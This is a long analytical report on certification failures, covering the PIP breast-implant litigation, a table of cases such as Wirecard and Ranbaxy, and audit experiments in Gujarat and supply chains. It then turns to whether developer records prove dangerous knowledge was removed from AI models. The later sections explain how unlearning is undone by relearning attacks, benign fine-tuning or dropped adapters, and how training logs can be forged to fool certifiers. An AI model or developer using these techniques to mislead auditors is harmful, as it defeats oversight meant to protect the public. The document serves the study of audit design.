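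Elisabeth Schmitt, a German patient, sued TÜV for €40,000, arguing that it would have discovered the fraud if it had read PIP's delivery notes and invoices. Germany's Federal Court of Justice asked the Court of Justice of the European Union what the directive required. That court ruled in *Judgment in Case C-219/15* (2017) that a notified body had no general duty to make unannounced inspections, examine devices or read the manufacturer's business records. But if it had evidence that a device might not comply, it had to take all the steps necessary to meet its obligations. The court added that the notified body's role was to protect patients, but left it to national law to decide when patients could claim damages.

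The best evidence against PIP was in its business records, which TÜV had no general duty to read. TÜV argued that only facts it knew could oblige it to investigate further. In October 2018 the Cour de cassation annulled the 2015 decision without having to settle that argument. According to Jones Day's (2019) summary of the ruling, TÜV's side had stated that it checked PIP's raw material records, so TÜV should have investigated further.

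Awkwardly, this reasoning might seem to put a certifier who never opened the purchasing records in a safer position than one who opened them and missed the problem. But TÜV could hardly have skipped those records. Its auditors had told criminal investigators that verifying the supply of raw materials was one of the first steps in a surveillance audit.

French appeal courts continued to disagree about TÜV's liability. In January 2021 the Versailles court sided with TÜV, according to TÜV Rheinland's *Decision of the Paris Court of Appeal* (2021). In February the Aix-en-Provence court ruled against TÜV and accepted claims from 13,456 women, according to the court's press release, *Confirmation des jugements du tribunal de commerce de Toulon* (2021). In May the Cour d'appel de Paris (2021) also held TÜV liable, but only for a period that Le Quotidien du Médecin gives as 1 September 2006 to 6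 April 2010.

In May 2023 the Cour de cassation confirmed that TÜV had failed in its duties of control, prudence and vigilance, but it rejected the dates from which the two lower courts had counted that failure. The Aix court had chosen April 2001, before the fraud began. The Paris court had chosen September 2006, although PIP's purchases had been too low well before then. The first final damages came only in January 2026, when the Toulon court awarded them to 371 women, most of them British. Their lawyer said the amounts ranged from €6,000 to €47,000, the Spanish news agency EFE reported.

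German courts took the opposite view. TÜV Rheinland counts more than 240 German decisions in its favour and says that courts in Belgium, Italy and Spain have also rejected claims. It maintains that it did what the law required and could not have detected the fraud with the means available to a private certifier. It also says that it was a victim of PIP's deception like everyone else, and French criminal courts agreed. They sentenced PIP's founder, Jean-Claude Mas, to four years in prison for fraud.

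TÜV could have been both a victim and careless, as EY arguably was at Wirecard. Its claim that PIP concealed every sign of the undeclared material is also hard to reconcile with the genuine NuSil purchase records. But TÜV is right that the directive did not generally require it to examine an implant, and the women who relied on the CE mark had little reason to know that.

### Surprise visits and tests of samples

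In September 2013, partly in response to PIP, the European Commission introduced measures under which notified bodies were to make unannounced inspections and check samples. The Schmitt ruling later created some doubt about whether these inspections were compulsory, according to Medtech Insight's *EU Court Ruling Throws Confusion On Need For Notified Body Unannounced Inspections*.

The EU's Medical Device Regulation, which replaced the directive, made the duty explicit. As adopted in 2017, it requires a notified body to audit a manufacturer at least once a year and to make an unannounced visit at least once every five years. The notified body must also test samples, which it can take from production or the market. For devices in the highest risk class, it must check, where appropriate, that the quantities of essential materials match the number of finished devices.

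Checking quantities would probably have exposed PIP sooner than surprise visits. If the five-year rule had applied when PIP switched gels in October 2002, the first surprise visit could have come as late as October 2007. An auditor comparing quantities could have found the missing gel in November 2004. A surprise visit, like the FDA's unannounced drug inspections, also helps only if the inspector looks beyond the written procedures.

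Taking samples from the market is a useful precaution. PIP could have offered an auditor an implant filled with NuSil gel, but controlling which implants a certifier took from a hospital or distributor would have been much harder.

Inspectors who examined PIP more closely in March 2010 found within days what TÜV had missed for more than seven years. But they already suspected PIP and had a tip-off, so their success is weak evidence of how often a routine surprise audit would uncover a similar fraud. Manufacturers also still choose and pay the notified bodies that carry out those audits.

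## What did the failures share, and does evidence beyond them agree?

The table compares the cases. Its second column uses the numbering from section 1: (1) the procedure is adequate, (2) the maker followed it, (3) the records are true, and (4) the records describe the product delivered.

| Case | Assumption that failed | Who controlled the evidence | Who paid the certifier | What exposed the defect | How long that took |
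|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boeing 737 MAX | Mainly 1 | Boeing, whose employees did most of the checking | The public paid the FAA; Boeing paid the employees who acted for it | Two crashes | About 19 months from approval to the first crash |
| Enron | 1 and 2 in its internal controls; 3 for Chewco | Enron | Enron | Enron's own correction, weeks before bankruptcy | About four years for Chewco |
| Wirecard | 3 | Wirecard, its partners and its trustee | Wirecard | Press reports and a special audit, then two banks' replies to EY | About five years from the first escrow accounts |
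| Bolar | 4 | Bolar, which supplied the test capsules | The public paid the FDA; Bolar paid the laboratory | A laboratory scientist who looked again at old samples | Almost two years from approval |
| Ranbaxy | 3 | Ranbaxy | The public | A former manager | Start unknown; three years from his first letter to the import ban |
| PIP | 3 and 4 | PIP | PIP | Rupture reports, a surgeon's warnings and a tip-off | More than seven years |

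In every case, the party under review produced most of the evidence or decided what the certifier would see. This was true even of evidence that looked independent. Bolar, for example, chose the capsules that an outside laboratory tested. The certifier also rarely found the defect itself. EY comes closest to an exception, because its question to the banks settled the matter, but the press and another audit firm had already raised doubts about the business.

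The cases differ more in who paid the certifier. Enron, Wirecard and PIP paid theirs, but Bolar and Ranbaxy did not employ the FDA reviewers who accepted their false data, so payment by the maker cannot explain all the failures. A publicly paid reviewer is not much better placed to catch false data than one the maker pays if both can read only what the maker sends.

The defects also had different causes. Boeing's employees mostly followed a procedure that did not require anyone to examine the right risk, whereas Ranbaxy and PIP falsified their records. Enron fits neither description well, because Andersen knew about many of the deals and accepted them.

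### Six failures do not give a failure rate

These cases are in the table because they went wrong, so they show how process certification can fail but not how often it does. Nearly all the failures involved certifiers relying on evidence that the maker produced. But certifiers also approve a great many sound products, nearly all of them on the same kind of evidence, so relying on it doesn't explain why some products failed.

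Choosing cases this way also distorts the column on exposure. When a certifier finds a defect before approval, there is usually no scandal, so the case doesn't reach the table. Suppose makers submit 100 defective products and certifiers stop 95 of them. The other five reach the public, and their defects come to light, if at all, through a crash, a journalist or an informant. Someone who studied only those five would conclude that certifiers never catch defects, and would conclude the same if certifiers had stopped only five products and let 95 through.

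The table also has a bias in the other direction, because it omits defects that nobody has discovered, and these may be the best hidden. The delays in the last column are therefore probably too short to represent hidden defects in general.

To estimate how often certification fails, researchers need a group of certified products chosen without regard to how they turned out, and a measurement of each that does not depend on the certifier. They rarely get both, but a study of factory pollution in India had both.

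### An experiment with pollution auditors

In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, ordered factories with high pollution potential to submit an outside audit every year. Most of the factories discussed here hired and paid a private firm to do the audit. The firm's auditors visited three times a year, measured pollutants in the wastewater and chimney gases, and reported to the state regulator.

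The system required audit teams to be recertified every two years and barred firms from auditing the same plant for more than three years in a row, and auditors who filed inaccurate reports could lose their certification. But plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type of plant, cost around 40,000 to carry out. At that price, many auditors presumably didn't take all the readings they reported.

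Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested whether different incentives would make the reports more accurate. Their sample was all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions, around Ahmedabad and Surat. They randomly assigned 233 plants to new rules for 2009 and 2010 and left the other 240 under the old ones.

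Under the new rules, the researchers chose each plant's auditor at random, and a central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees. Staff from engineering colleges returned unannounced to repeat a random 20 percent of the readings, typically about ten days after the auditor's visit. In the second year, pay also depended on accuracy, which the researchers measured by the average gap between an auditor's readings and these repeat readings, called back-checks, giving water and air pollutants equal weight. They needed an average because pollution varies from day to day, so a single mismatch is weak evidence that the auditor was inaccurate. The most accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

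Late in the second year, the colleges also took measurements at a sample of plants that were under the old rules, without warning the auditors or passing the results to the regulator. Duflo and colleagues used these measurements to estimate how often ordinary audits were false.

Auditors very often reported plants as compliant when they were not. For suspended particulate matter, the dust and soot in chimney gases, auditors reported 7 percent of plants as over the legal limit, while the back-checks found 59 percent over it. Auditors also put 73 percent of plants at between 75 and 100 percent of the limit. The back-checks put only 19 percent in that range, though they should have found the same cluster if plants were aiming for it to save money. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29 percent of readings as compliant.

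The new rules cut these false reports by 23 percentage points, or about 80 percent, but did not eliminate them. For particulate matter, 39 percent of the auditors' readings still fell just below the limit, compared with 14 percent of the back-checks.

Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once, and the same firm reported compliance 18 percentage points less often under the new ones. This suggests the difference did not arise simply because better auditors were keener to join the scheme. However, the comparison does not adjust for how polluted each plant really was. When the researchers adjusted for this using the gap between audit and back-check, the estimate for these firms was smaller and no longer statistically significant.

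### Did the factories pollute less?

More honest reports are of limited value if the factories keep polluting as much as before. About six months after the last audits, surveyors took samples at 408 of the plants and found that average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at those under the new rules. Most of the improvement was in wastewater, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance.

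The size of this effect is uncertain because several plants under the old rules had extremely high readings. When Duflo and colleagues capped the most extreme values, the reduction shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations. They thought the high readings were genuine because those plants had a history of violations and their other samples were also far above average.

The share of readings within the legal limits rose by only 2.7 percentage points, which could easily be due to chance. The plants that cleaned up were the dirtiest, and many of them remained over the limit.

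The regulator's penalties plausibly explain this. When its own inspectors found a plant polluting at more than ten times the limit, over 70 percent of its actions were closure warnings or orders to cut off the power. For plants less than 50 percent over the limit, the figure was under 10 percent. A moderate polluter therefore risked little from an accurate report. The experiment suggests that accurate certification can change what makers do, but mainly when somebody acts on the results.

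### Which part of the reform worked?

Random assignment, central payment, back-checks and accuracy pay all applied to every plant under the new rules, so the experiment cannot separate their effects. The sample was too small to test each one on its own.

The evidence on accuracy pay, which began only in the second year, is weaker. Auditors under the new rules reported falling pollution through 2009, then a jump of about 0.26 standard deviations at the start of 2010. Auditors under the old rules reported no similar jump, and the plants had probably not all suddenly become dirtier, so accuracy pay is a likely cause. But the researchers did not randomise its introduction, and they also reallocated auditors at the start of that year, so something else may have contributed.

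Duflo and colleagues doubted that some parts of the reform would work alone. If a central pool paid auditors more but nobody checked their work, they could keep the extra money and go on inventing figures. Back-checks alone would be a weak incentive if plants still chose their auditors, because a reputation for leniency would still bring in business. These arguments are sensible, but the experiment did not test them.

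### Why extra inspections achieved little

While the audit experiment was running, the same researchers tried a simpler reform, which was to send the regulator's inspectors more often. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2018), in *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, doubled the rate of inspection at one group of plants and required the regulator to assign the extra visits at random. Compliance rose only slightly. (The audit study left these plants out of its pollution estimates, to keep the two effects apart.)

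More inspections might still help fix certification, since Duflo and colleagues suggest that the problem was where the inspectors went. The random visits turned up fewer extreme violators than the visits the regulator chose. When choosing for itself, the regulator inspected half the plants less than once a year and might visit those it expected to be dirtiest ten times. Duflo and colleagues then used the experiment to model these choices. In their simulations, the regulator's chosen inspections reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones, though nobody observed this difference directly. The researchers also found that the regulator had poor information about pollution, so even its chosen visits could have been better aimed.

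Random checks were part of the successful reform in one experiment and seem to have been the weakness of the other, but they checked auditors in the first and plants in the second. A random back-check could catch any auditor who had invented a reading, and by the second year auditors lost money if their readings matched the back-checks poorly. Random inspections usually reached plants that were not among the worst, and the regulator was unlikely to punish such a plant severely even if it was over the limit.

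Targeted checks are better for finding the worst offenders if the certifier has decent information, as the FDA had for its second visit to Ranbaxy's Paonta Sahib plant. Random checks can show how common a problem is even when the certifier suspects nobody, as with PIP, whose certifier had apparently never suspected that the company was using industrial gel.

### Who pays, and who does the audit?

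Companies that buy goods from factories abroad often hire private auditors to check working conditions there. These audits have also failed. In 2012, a fire killed hundreds of workers at a factory in Pakistan that auditors had certified under a respected labour standard just weeks earlier. Locked exits and barred windows trapped some of the workers.

Short, Toffel and Hugill (2016), in *Monitoring Global Supply Chains*, studied a much larger and more ordinary set of such audits. They obtained records of 16,795 audits that one large auditing company conducted at 5,819 factories in 66 countries between 2004 and 2009. The auditors looked for violations such as child labour, excessive hours and blocked fire exits, and reported an average of 6.5 per audit.

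Auditors reported 8 percent fewer violations when the factory or its agent paid than when the buyer did (5.9 instead of 6.5). The analysis compared audits of the same factory, so the gap does not simply reflect differences between factories. The buyer nearly always decided who would pay, and the researchers' interviews suggested that a factory's record did not influence the decision. Still, the payer was not assigned at random, and the study was designed to examine auditors' characteristics and included the payer only as a control.

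The auditors' training also mattered. A team reported about 0.14 more violations for each additional in-house course its best-trained member had taken, so it would report about one more if that member had taken nine courses rather than two. Having a team member with a postgraduate degree made no clear difference. More experienced teams reported more violations, though each extra year added less, and all-male teams reported fewer than mixed or all-female ones.

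Familiarity seemed to have the opposite effect to training. Teams reported 4 percent fewer violations when at least one member had audited the factory before. Short and colleagues had predicted this because they thought returning auditors would look for the same problems as last time and might grow friendly with the managers. The result fits what French judges found at PIP, where the auditors became closer to the company over the years.

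Unannounced audits, which many reformers have recommended, found about 0.2 more violations than announced ones, a difference that could be due to chance. They could still help in cases like PIP's, where employees hid the evidence before each visit. Locked exits and missing first-aid kits may be harder to hide than a few drums of gel, or factories may not have tried to hide them.

The study has no independent measure of factory conditions, so when one team reports fewer violations than another, it may have missed some, or the other team may have been too strict. The Gujarat back-checks were designed to avoid this problem. The 8 percent gap is therefore hard to compare with the 80 percent fall in false reports in Gujarat. The gap may also be small because buyers usually controlled these audits, even when factories paid for them. In Gujarat, plants under the old rules both chose and paid their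 auditors, which gave the auditors a stronger reason to please them.

### The case for independent payment and back-checks

The evidence that changing who pays would do much by itself is modest. It comes mainly from the gap in the supply-chain audits and from one part of a successful package of changes in Gujarat. The drug cases show that public funding is not enough. Brundage and colleagues want people to urgently explore how AI auditors could rely less on income from the companies they audit. That seems worthwhile, but the evidence gives more reason to expect results if somebody also checks the auditors' work.

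A certifier can deter a lot of false reporting with back-checks that repeat a fairly small part of the auditors' work, as long as someone compares the results and imposes a penalty. If each visit has an independent 20 percent chance of a back-check and an auditor invents the figures for ten visits, the chance that none of the ten is checked is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11 percent. For twenty visits, it is about 1 percent.

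How much this would have helped depends on what the checker repeated. Independent measurements of implants taken from hospitals would have had a good chance of exposing PIP. At Bolar, the checker would have needed to buy the drug from a pharmacy instead of retesting the capsules the company had supplied. At Ranbaxy, nobody could go back and run a three-month stability test the company had skipped years earlier, but new tests on drugs already on sale could have revealed some that were breaking down too soon.

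Repeating the tests that Boeing submitted for the 737 MAX would probably have helped little, because they did not include the most important result. An independent team would have needed the expertise and freedom to choose its own tests, and a scheme like Gujarat's provides neither.

Pollution is also unusually easy to check. A technician can return to the same pipe within two weeks, use the same method and compare the result with the auditor's. Duflo and colleagues put the cost of their reform at about $1,300 per plant and the benefits at about $7,300, though they called these figures far from definitive. Certifiers of products that are harder to measure would have to pay more for a less conclusive check. The researchers followed the Gujarat reform for only two years and warned that its effects might fade if the back-checkers began to collude with the auditors.

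## How much can a developer's own records prove about knowledge removed from an AI model?

The knowledge inside an AI model is harder to measure than the pollution from a factory in Gujarat, so a certifier is likely to begin with the developer's own records. Developers produce much the same records whether they filter the training data or make the model unlearn something after training. To see how much these records can prove, it helps to assume at first that everyone involved is honest.

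### A file with every box ticked

Larkfield, an invented company, has trained a language model and promised a regulator that it will remove knowledge that could help someone make a biological weapon. Its staff are competent, follow their own procedure and keep truthful records. Their file contains five documents, with every box ticked.

Larkfield's biologists first define what must be removed by choosing six topics and collecting 20,000 papers on them. This proves what the company meant to remove, but not that the list covers everything a weapon-maker would need, so the first assumption in section 1, that the procedure is adequate, remains unproven. The same facts may appear in textbooks or forum posts that nobody listed. Larkfield measures its success with WMDP (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy), a public set of multiple-choice questions. The biology part, WMDP-Bio, covers knowledge that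 is related to biological threats but harmless in itself. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) points out that WMDP-Bio tests factual knowledge and does not directly measure whether a model could help with an attack.

The next record lists the unlearning run's code, settings and finish time. If the record is accurate, Larkfield followed its procedure, as the second assumption requires. But a run can finish without errors and still only suppress the knowledge instead of removing it.

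The training log is more detailed. It can include copies of the model saved during training, the batch of data used at each step and the settings, so a certifier can repeat a step and see whether the result matches. If the developer is dishonest, this is a much weaker check on the third assumption, that the records are true, than it seems, for reasons given at the end of this section.

In its internal evaluation, Larkfield reports that the model's score on WMDP-Bio fell from 64 to 30 percent. Guessing among the four answers would score about 25 percent. The result proves that the model did badly on those questions in multiple-choice format. The format matters because O'Brien and colleagues found that always picking the longest answer scores 46 percent on WMDP-Bio. They discarded every question that three other models could answer from the choices alone.

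A low WMDP score also doesn't show what else changed in the model. In *Beyond forgetting*, Dang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) used several methods to unlearn the same material from a model called Zephyr-7B. Two of the resulting models had almost the same WMDP score, 25.4 and 26.5 percent. But in a sentiment test, one correctly classified 77 percent of the negative sentences and the other only 44 percent, compared with 83 percent for the original model. The WMDP line of Larkfield's evaluation would not show this difference.

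The last document is the release record, which gives a digital fingerprint of the file containing the model's weights (its numerical parameters). If a certifier computes the same fingerprint from the delivered file, that file is the one Larkfield tested. A match is strong evidence for the fourth assumption, that the records describe the product delivered, and no such check was available for Bolar's capsules.

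But the fingerprint of one file doesn't show what else the developer delivers with it. In *BLADE*, Toufikuzzaman, Mousavi and Lee (2026) unlearn by training adapters, small sets of extra parameters attached to the original weights. On a model with 7 billion parameters, the adapters make up about 0.2 percent of the total. The researchers mention as a practical benefit that switching the adapters off leaves the original model intact. If Larkfield released its model in that form, anyone who had the files could recover the knowledge by leaving out the adapters.

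### Why unlearned knowledge comes back

Larkfield's scores come from a real experiment. Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, tested several unlearning methods on Llama-3.1-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters. One method, MLP Breaking, changes the output of the layers thought to store facts until it no longer resembles the original. This cut the model's WMDP-Bio score from 64.0 to 29.9 percent.

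They then ran a relearning test, having split the material into two parts that shared as little information as possible and unlearned both. They retrained the model on the larger part, 80 percent of the material, and tested it on the other 20 percent. The retraining data contained little information about the held-back questions, so most of any improvement had to come from knowledge still in the model. The score rose to 58.8 percent, close to its level before unlearning.

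The table gives the percentage of correct answers for several methods, with a second set of questions about computer attacks (WMDP-Cyber).

| Method | Biology, after unlearning | Biology, after relearning | Cyber, after unlearning | Cyber, after relearning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 64.0 | – | 57.6 | – |
| RMU | 26.7 | 49.8 | 28.7 | 54.6 |
| MLP Breaking | 29.9 | 58.8 | 27.3 | 55.8 |
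| MLP Breaking + CIR | 22.1 | 29.7 | 20.2 | 37.2 |
| MLP Breaking + CIR + MCU | 22.8 | 26.4 | 25.9 | 31.6 |

RMU, an older method, pushes the model's internal activity on unwanted text towards a random target. CIR and MCU are additions meant to make unlearning last.

The explanation that Xiao and colleagues give for the poor results starts from how a model represents text. Each layer turns a piece of text into a long list of numbers. Across many texts on the unwanted topics, these lists vary mostly along a few directions, called dominant components. Each of the many remaining directions, the minor components, accounts for little of the variation. Unlearning mainly changes the model along the dominant directions. Relearning works along them too, and often undid more than 90 percent of the change there. In a simplified mathematical model, the share of the change along direction k that relearning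 undoes is about

1 − exp(−cσₖ²T),

where σₖ² is the variance along that direction, T is the number of relearning steps and c is a constant. Suppose that cσₖ²T equals 3 for a dominant direction. Relearning then undoes 95 percent of the change. Along a minor direction with a hundredth of the variance, the same number of steps undoes only 3 percent.

Minor Component Unlearning (MCU), the paper's own method, therefore leaves out the dominant directions when it calculates what to change, so the changes are made in directions that are harder to reverse. CIR does something similar at a different stage of the calculation. With both added, the biology score after relearning was 26.4 percent, barely above guessing, and the model's general knowledge was almost unharmed. MCU alone lowered MLP Breaking's score after relearning only from 58.8 to 57.5 percent.

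The result can also depend on a single setting, the number of directions that MCU ignores. With two, the biology score after relearning was 36.7 percent, and with four it was 24.3 percent. Before relearning, the two versions scored within about one point of each other. Larkfield could run either version, log the setting accurately and report an excellent evaluation, and a certifier could not tell from the file which version had worked.

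This is the kind of honest failure described in section 1. Even the best row in the table covers only one kind of attack. Xiao and colleagues warn that practitioners may mistake unlearning for a complete guarantee of safety, and they recommend independent audits.

### Harmless text can bring it back too

A relearning attack is normally a deliberate attempt to restore removed knowledge. But customers often train a model further on their own material for ordinary reasons, and this can also restore the knowledge.

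Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, studied this with TOFU, a benchmark of 4,000 questions and answers about 200 made-up authors. They took a Llama-2-7b model that had learned the whole benchmark and made it unlearn ten of the authors. Then they trained it on one of two harmless sets of questions and checked whether it could again give the ten authors' full names. One set asked about the same ten authors, for instance where they were born, and the other asked for the full names of different authors.

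In one comparison, after 50 steps of gradient ascent (training in reverse, to make the unwanted answers less likely), training on questions about other authors restored the missing names within a few steps. Training on questions about the same authors as the target questions restored nothing, however long it lasted, although these questions contained the missing names and so would seem the greater risk. The form of the sentence made the difference. On a scale from 0 to 1 that compares texts character by character, the questions about other authors scored 0.45 for similarity to the target questions, and those about the same authors scored 0.23.

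Earlier research had suggested that how much removed knowledge a model recovers depends on the topic of the text it is later trained on. Yoon and colleagues think this result came partly from the design of the earlier comparison, which used data sets of different sizes and so trained for more steps on some than on others. When they used the same number of steps for every set and counted the best result reached during training, most of the advantage of on-topic text disappeared. In a test with Harry Potter trivia, "Lorem ipsum" filler text restored about as much knowledge as passages about Harry Potter did.

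The paper also reports a partial remedy, which is to rewrite the unwanted material in many different sentence forms before unlearning it. This consistently suppressed the recovery and made unlearning faster. The main experiment used invented facts that a model had learned through a little extra training, and knowledge that appears thousands of times in a model's training data may behave differently. But the trivia test suggests that the problem is not confined to invented facts.

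This weakens the release record as evidence for the certifier, because Larkfield's fingerprint identifies the model only as it was on the day it left the company. If a customer then trains the model on a few thousand of its own support questions, the customer's users get a model that nobody has evaluated, even though neither company has done anything wrong.

### How would a model that never saw the data score?

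A low score on the unwanted questions is an odd target, because the standard for exact unlearning is a model trained without the data. Developers seldom have such a model for comparison because retraining is so expensive. *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) cites a cost of more than $100 million for training GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model. Researchers can make this comparison on small models, and it shows that the lowest score is not the best one.

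Lu and colleagues trained a model on TOFU without the unwanted authors and measured how likely it was to give the true answers about them. The likelihoods varied widely between questions because the rest of the training data made some answers easier to guess. A developer who pushes every likelihood as low as possible will therefore push some below the level of a model that never saw those authors. When asked which of an invented author's books showed the influence of his father's work as a radiologist, the model that had never seen the author made up a plausible title, "The X-Ray of Shadows". A model ruined by excessive unlearning repeated the word "keen", but it scored better when judged by how unlikely its output was.

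The same thing happens with more sophisticated measures. Toufikuzzaman and colleagues give each model a single score that combines how much it has forgotten with how useful it remains. On a model with about a billion parameters, their removal method scored at least 0.80 on all three versions of the TOFU test. On the version that removes 1 percent of the authors, the model retrained without the data scored 0.655. No method can remove knowledge of an author more thoroughly than never training on data about that author, so the extra points must come from something other than removal.

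Lu and colleagues note that if a developer trains a model to refuse questions about the removed data, the refusals make it obvious whose data the developer removed. A certifier who sees a very low score in Larkfield's evaluation should therefore ask what a model trained without the data would have scored, and Larkfield probably can't say.

### Filtering the data before training

With data filtering, a developer can come much closer to the ideal, since the released model was never trained on whatever the filter caught. O'Brien and colleagues trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, some on filtered data and some on unfiltered data.

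The researchers had another language model extract key terms from 24,453 documents on the unwanted biology, then flagged any training document that contained at least two of these terms. About 92 percent of the documents in the main phase of training were not flagged and stayed in without further review. In the strictest version, the researchers removed every flagged document, which came to 8.4 percent of the documents in the main phase and 9.4 percent in a shorter final phase. In a milder version, a small classifier reviewed the flagged documents in the final phase and cleared about half of them. Running the classifier took less than 1 percent of the computing power used for training.

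A developer's records of filtering training data are worth more than records of unlearning, because a certifier can read the list of terms, the discarded documents and the remaining ones. The certifier can search the remaining documents for a dangerous paper, or estimate the filter's errors from a sample, though the estimate will be rough. If they read 3,000 randomly chosen remaining documents and find none that should have been removed, they can be 95 percent confident that fewer than about one in a thousand are bad. In a collection of 200 million documents, that still allows for up to about 200,000 bad ones. Searching for likely misses, such as papers in other languages that contain none of the English terms, would probably be a better use of time.

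The filtered models also held up much better than unlearned ones. They did no better than chance on questions they had to answer without seeing a list of choices, and the researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities. The researchers then tried to teach them the missing biology, with up to 10,000 training steps on about 300 million tokens (words or parts of words) of relevant text. The filtered models resisted this more than ten times as well as models protected by existing methods applied after training. Further training on ordinary Wikipedia text made no difference to them, but it quickly undid circuit breaking, a method that scrambles a model's internal handling of harmful text.

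These results can't be ranked against MCU's because the two experiments used different models, training data and questions. But filtering has an advantage in principle. A filtered model has to learn the missing facts from the attacker's text, while an unlearned model may need only a little retraining to recover what it still holds. Anyone can do that retraining once the weights are public. *Deep Ignorance*, a post by EleutherAI, the research group that led the work, argues that suppression after training is plausible only where people reach the model exclusively through services that the developer monitors.

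An attack that directly altered the models' internal activity was surprisingly effective on multiple-choice questions but failed when the models had to answer without choices. The researchers suspect the models learned general tricks for multiple-choice tests from the attack.

Filtering could not prevent a model from using knowledge supplied in its prompt. O'Brien and colleagues used a language model to help write 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers. When they put the relevant abstract in the prompt, the filtered models answered well. Adding circuit breaking stopped this, but no combination of defences withstood an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied the text. They add that a model with a search tool may offer an attacker little extra help, since the attacker could use the search tool directly. That argument is fair for simple facts, but less reassuring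 if the attacker needs a model to explain what they have found.

Filtering also leaves in place all the permitted material, from which a capable model might work out something forbidden. The filtered models kept their school and college biology, as the researchers intended. They were small and answered mostly factual questions, so the experiment is weak evidence of what a much stronger model could infer from the same textbooks. Unexpectedly, the filtered models' scores often rose after the researchers trained them on deliberately false documents about biological threats, which is a reason for caution. The researchers suspect that the false documents still made the models familiar enough with biology to exploit weaknesses in the questions.

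In a statement published by the University of Oxford (2025), Stephen Casper, one of the lead researchers, said that a model trained this way "had no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities". The experiments support only the weaker claim that such capabilities are much harder to train back in. His paper also found that by August 2025 several leading developers had publicly mentioned filtering their training data for harmful content, but none had given precise details of what they removed, how much they removed, or how they knew the filter had worked.

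### What a mathematical certificate covers

Some unlearning methods come with a proof. If Larkfield could use one, its file would contain a mathematical guarantee as well as test scores.

The guarantee compares the unlearned model with a reference model that never used the unwanted data. Training involves chance, so each of them is really a range of possible models with different probabilities. An unlearning method is (ε, δ)-certified if, for every set S of possible models,

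Pr[unlearned model is in S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[reference model is in S] + δ,

and if the same holds with the two models swapped. The number δ is a small allowance for exceptions. With δ at zero and ε at 0.1, no outcome can be more than about 10.5 percent likelier under one procedure than under the other, so nobody who examines the model can learn much about whether it once contained the data. With ε at 50, the permitted factor is about 5 × 10²¹, and the guarantee is worthless.

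Proving such a bound requires knowing how far removing some data could move the finished model. This is manageable when the loss, the measure of error that training reduces, is convex, or shaped like a bowl. Removing a few data points then shifts the bottom of the bowl by a limited distance, and a little random noise can hide the shift. The loss of a large language model has many valleys, and training without the data might end up in a different one. *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms* (Sarmasarkar, Koloskova and Koyejo, 2026) reports that most certified methods need a convex loss or a single best solution, and that only a handful of recent ones need neither. The formal analysis of one of these, rewind-to-delete, covers only training that uses the whole data set at every step, which is impractical for a large language model.

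They also devised a way to test such guarantees. An auditor repeatedly trains a model and makes it unlearn a random selection of data, then guesses from the finished model which data were selected. The more often the guesses are right, the higher the minimum possible value of ε. This minimum was very small for the certified methods they tested, but frequently above 50 or 60 for common methods without a proof, including gradient ascent.

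This is good evidence that the proofs mean something, and that a method can look reasonable but remove very little. But a low value only means that the auditor failed to refute the guarantee. The tests used a standard set of small images and Shakespeare's text, and the auditor had to repeat all the training and unlearning many times. That would be prohibitively expensive with a model that costs $100 million to train.

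Larger and faster methods would still guarantee only the removal of listed data, while the regulator is worried about knowledge. Suppose Larkfield removes its 20,000 papers with a perfect method, so that ε and δ are both zero. If a textbook in the remaining data explains the same technique, both the reference model and Larkfield's model have learned it from the textbook. The certificate would be correct, but the model could still explain the technique. Whether the certificate addresses the regulator's concern would again depend on the definition at the front of the file.

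### Can the weights show which data went in?

Sometimes the certifier's question is about the data itself. If a company had no right to use someone's medical records, that person may want to know that the model no longer depends on them, whether or not it can recite them. Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021) argue in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* that it is impossible to determine this from the finished weights.

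Their argument rests on how training works. At each step, the developer takes a small batch of examples, calculates how each one would change the weights, and applies the average:

new weights = old weights − η × (average gradient of the batch),

where η sets the size of the step and a gradient is the change that one example calls for. Many different batches have the same average. Two examples with gradients of 3 and 5 average 4, and so do two with gradients of 2 and 6. Real gradients have as many numbers as the model has parameters, so an exact match is harder to find, but the researchers proved that close matches exist under realistic assumptions and found some for standard models and data sets. A developer can go through the training history, find every batch that contained the disputed record and replace it with a batch that did not but would have moved the weights in almost the same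 way. They call this forging.

The same weights can therefore result from training with or without the record. If unlearning means having weights that the developer could have reached without the record, the developer may meet the definition without changing anything.

Forging also defeats the training log. A certifier who repeats a step has to accept small differences, because computers round numbers slightly differently, and a forged batch can fall within that tolerance. Researchers originally proposed such logs to prove who had trained a model, since a thief who had stolen only the finished model would find it very hard to invent a whole training history. But the developer already has the genuine history and needs to alter only a few entries. If Larkfield were dishonest, it could falsify the entries that mattered in its log, the most detailed document in its file, and every step the certifier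 repeated would still check out.

Thudi and colleagues conclude that the only auditable claim a developer can make about unlearning is that it used a particular algorithm designed to allow outside scrutiny. This applies to certified methods too, because a proof about an algorithm is no use unless the developer actually ran it. They suggest verifiable computation, a family of techniques for proving to an outsider that a program ran as claimed.

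This is the best argument for keeping process evidence, and it is stronger than the one from aviation in section 1. With enough testing time, someone could measure the failure rate of an aircraft system that fails once in a billion hours, but no amount of time spent examining a model's weights would prove that the developer had never used a record.

However, the argument applies only to proof that data were absent, and evidence that they were present can still be very strong. If a model reproduces three pages of a private letter word for word, hardly anyone will believe that it learned them from other people's letters.

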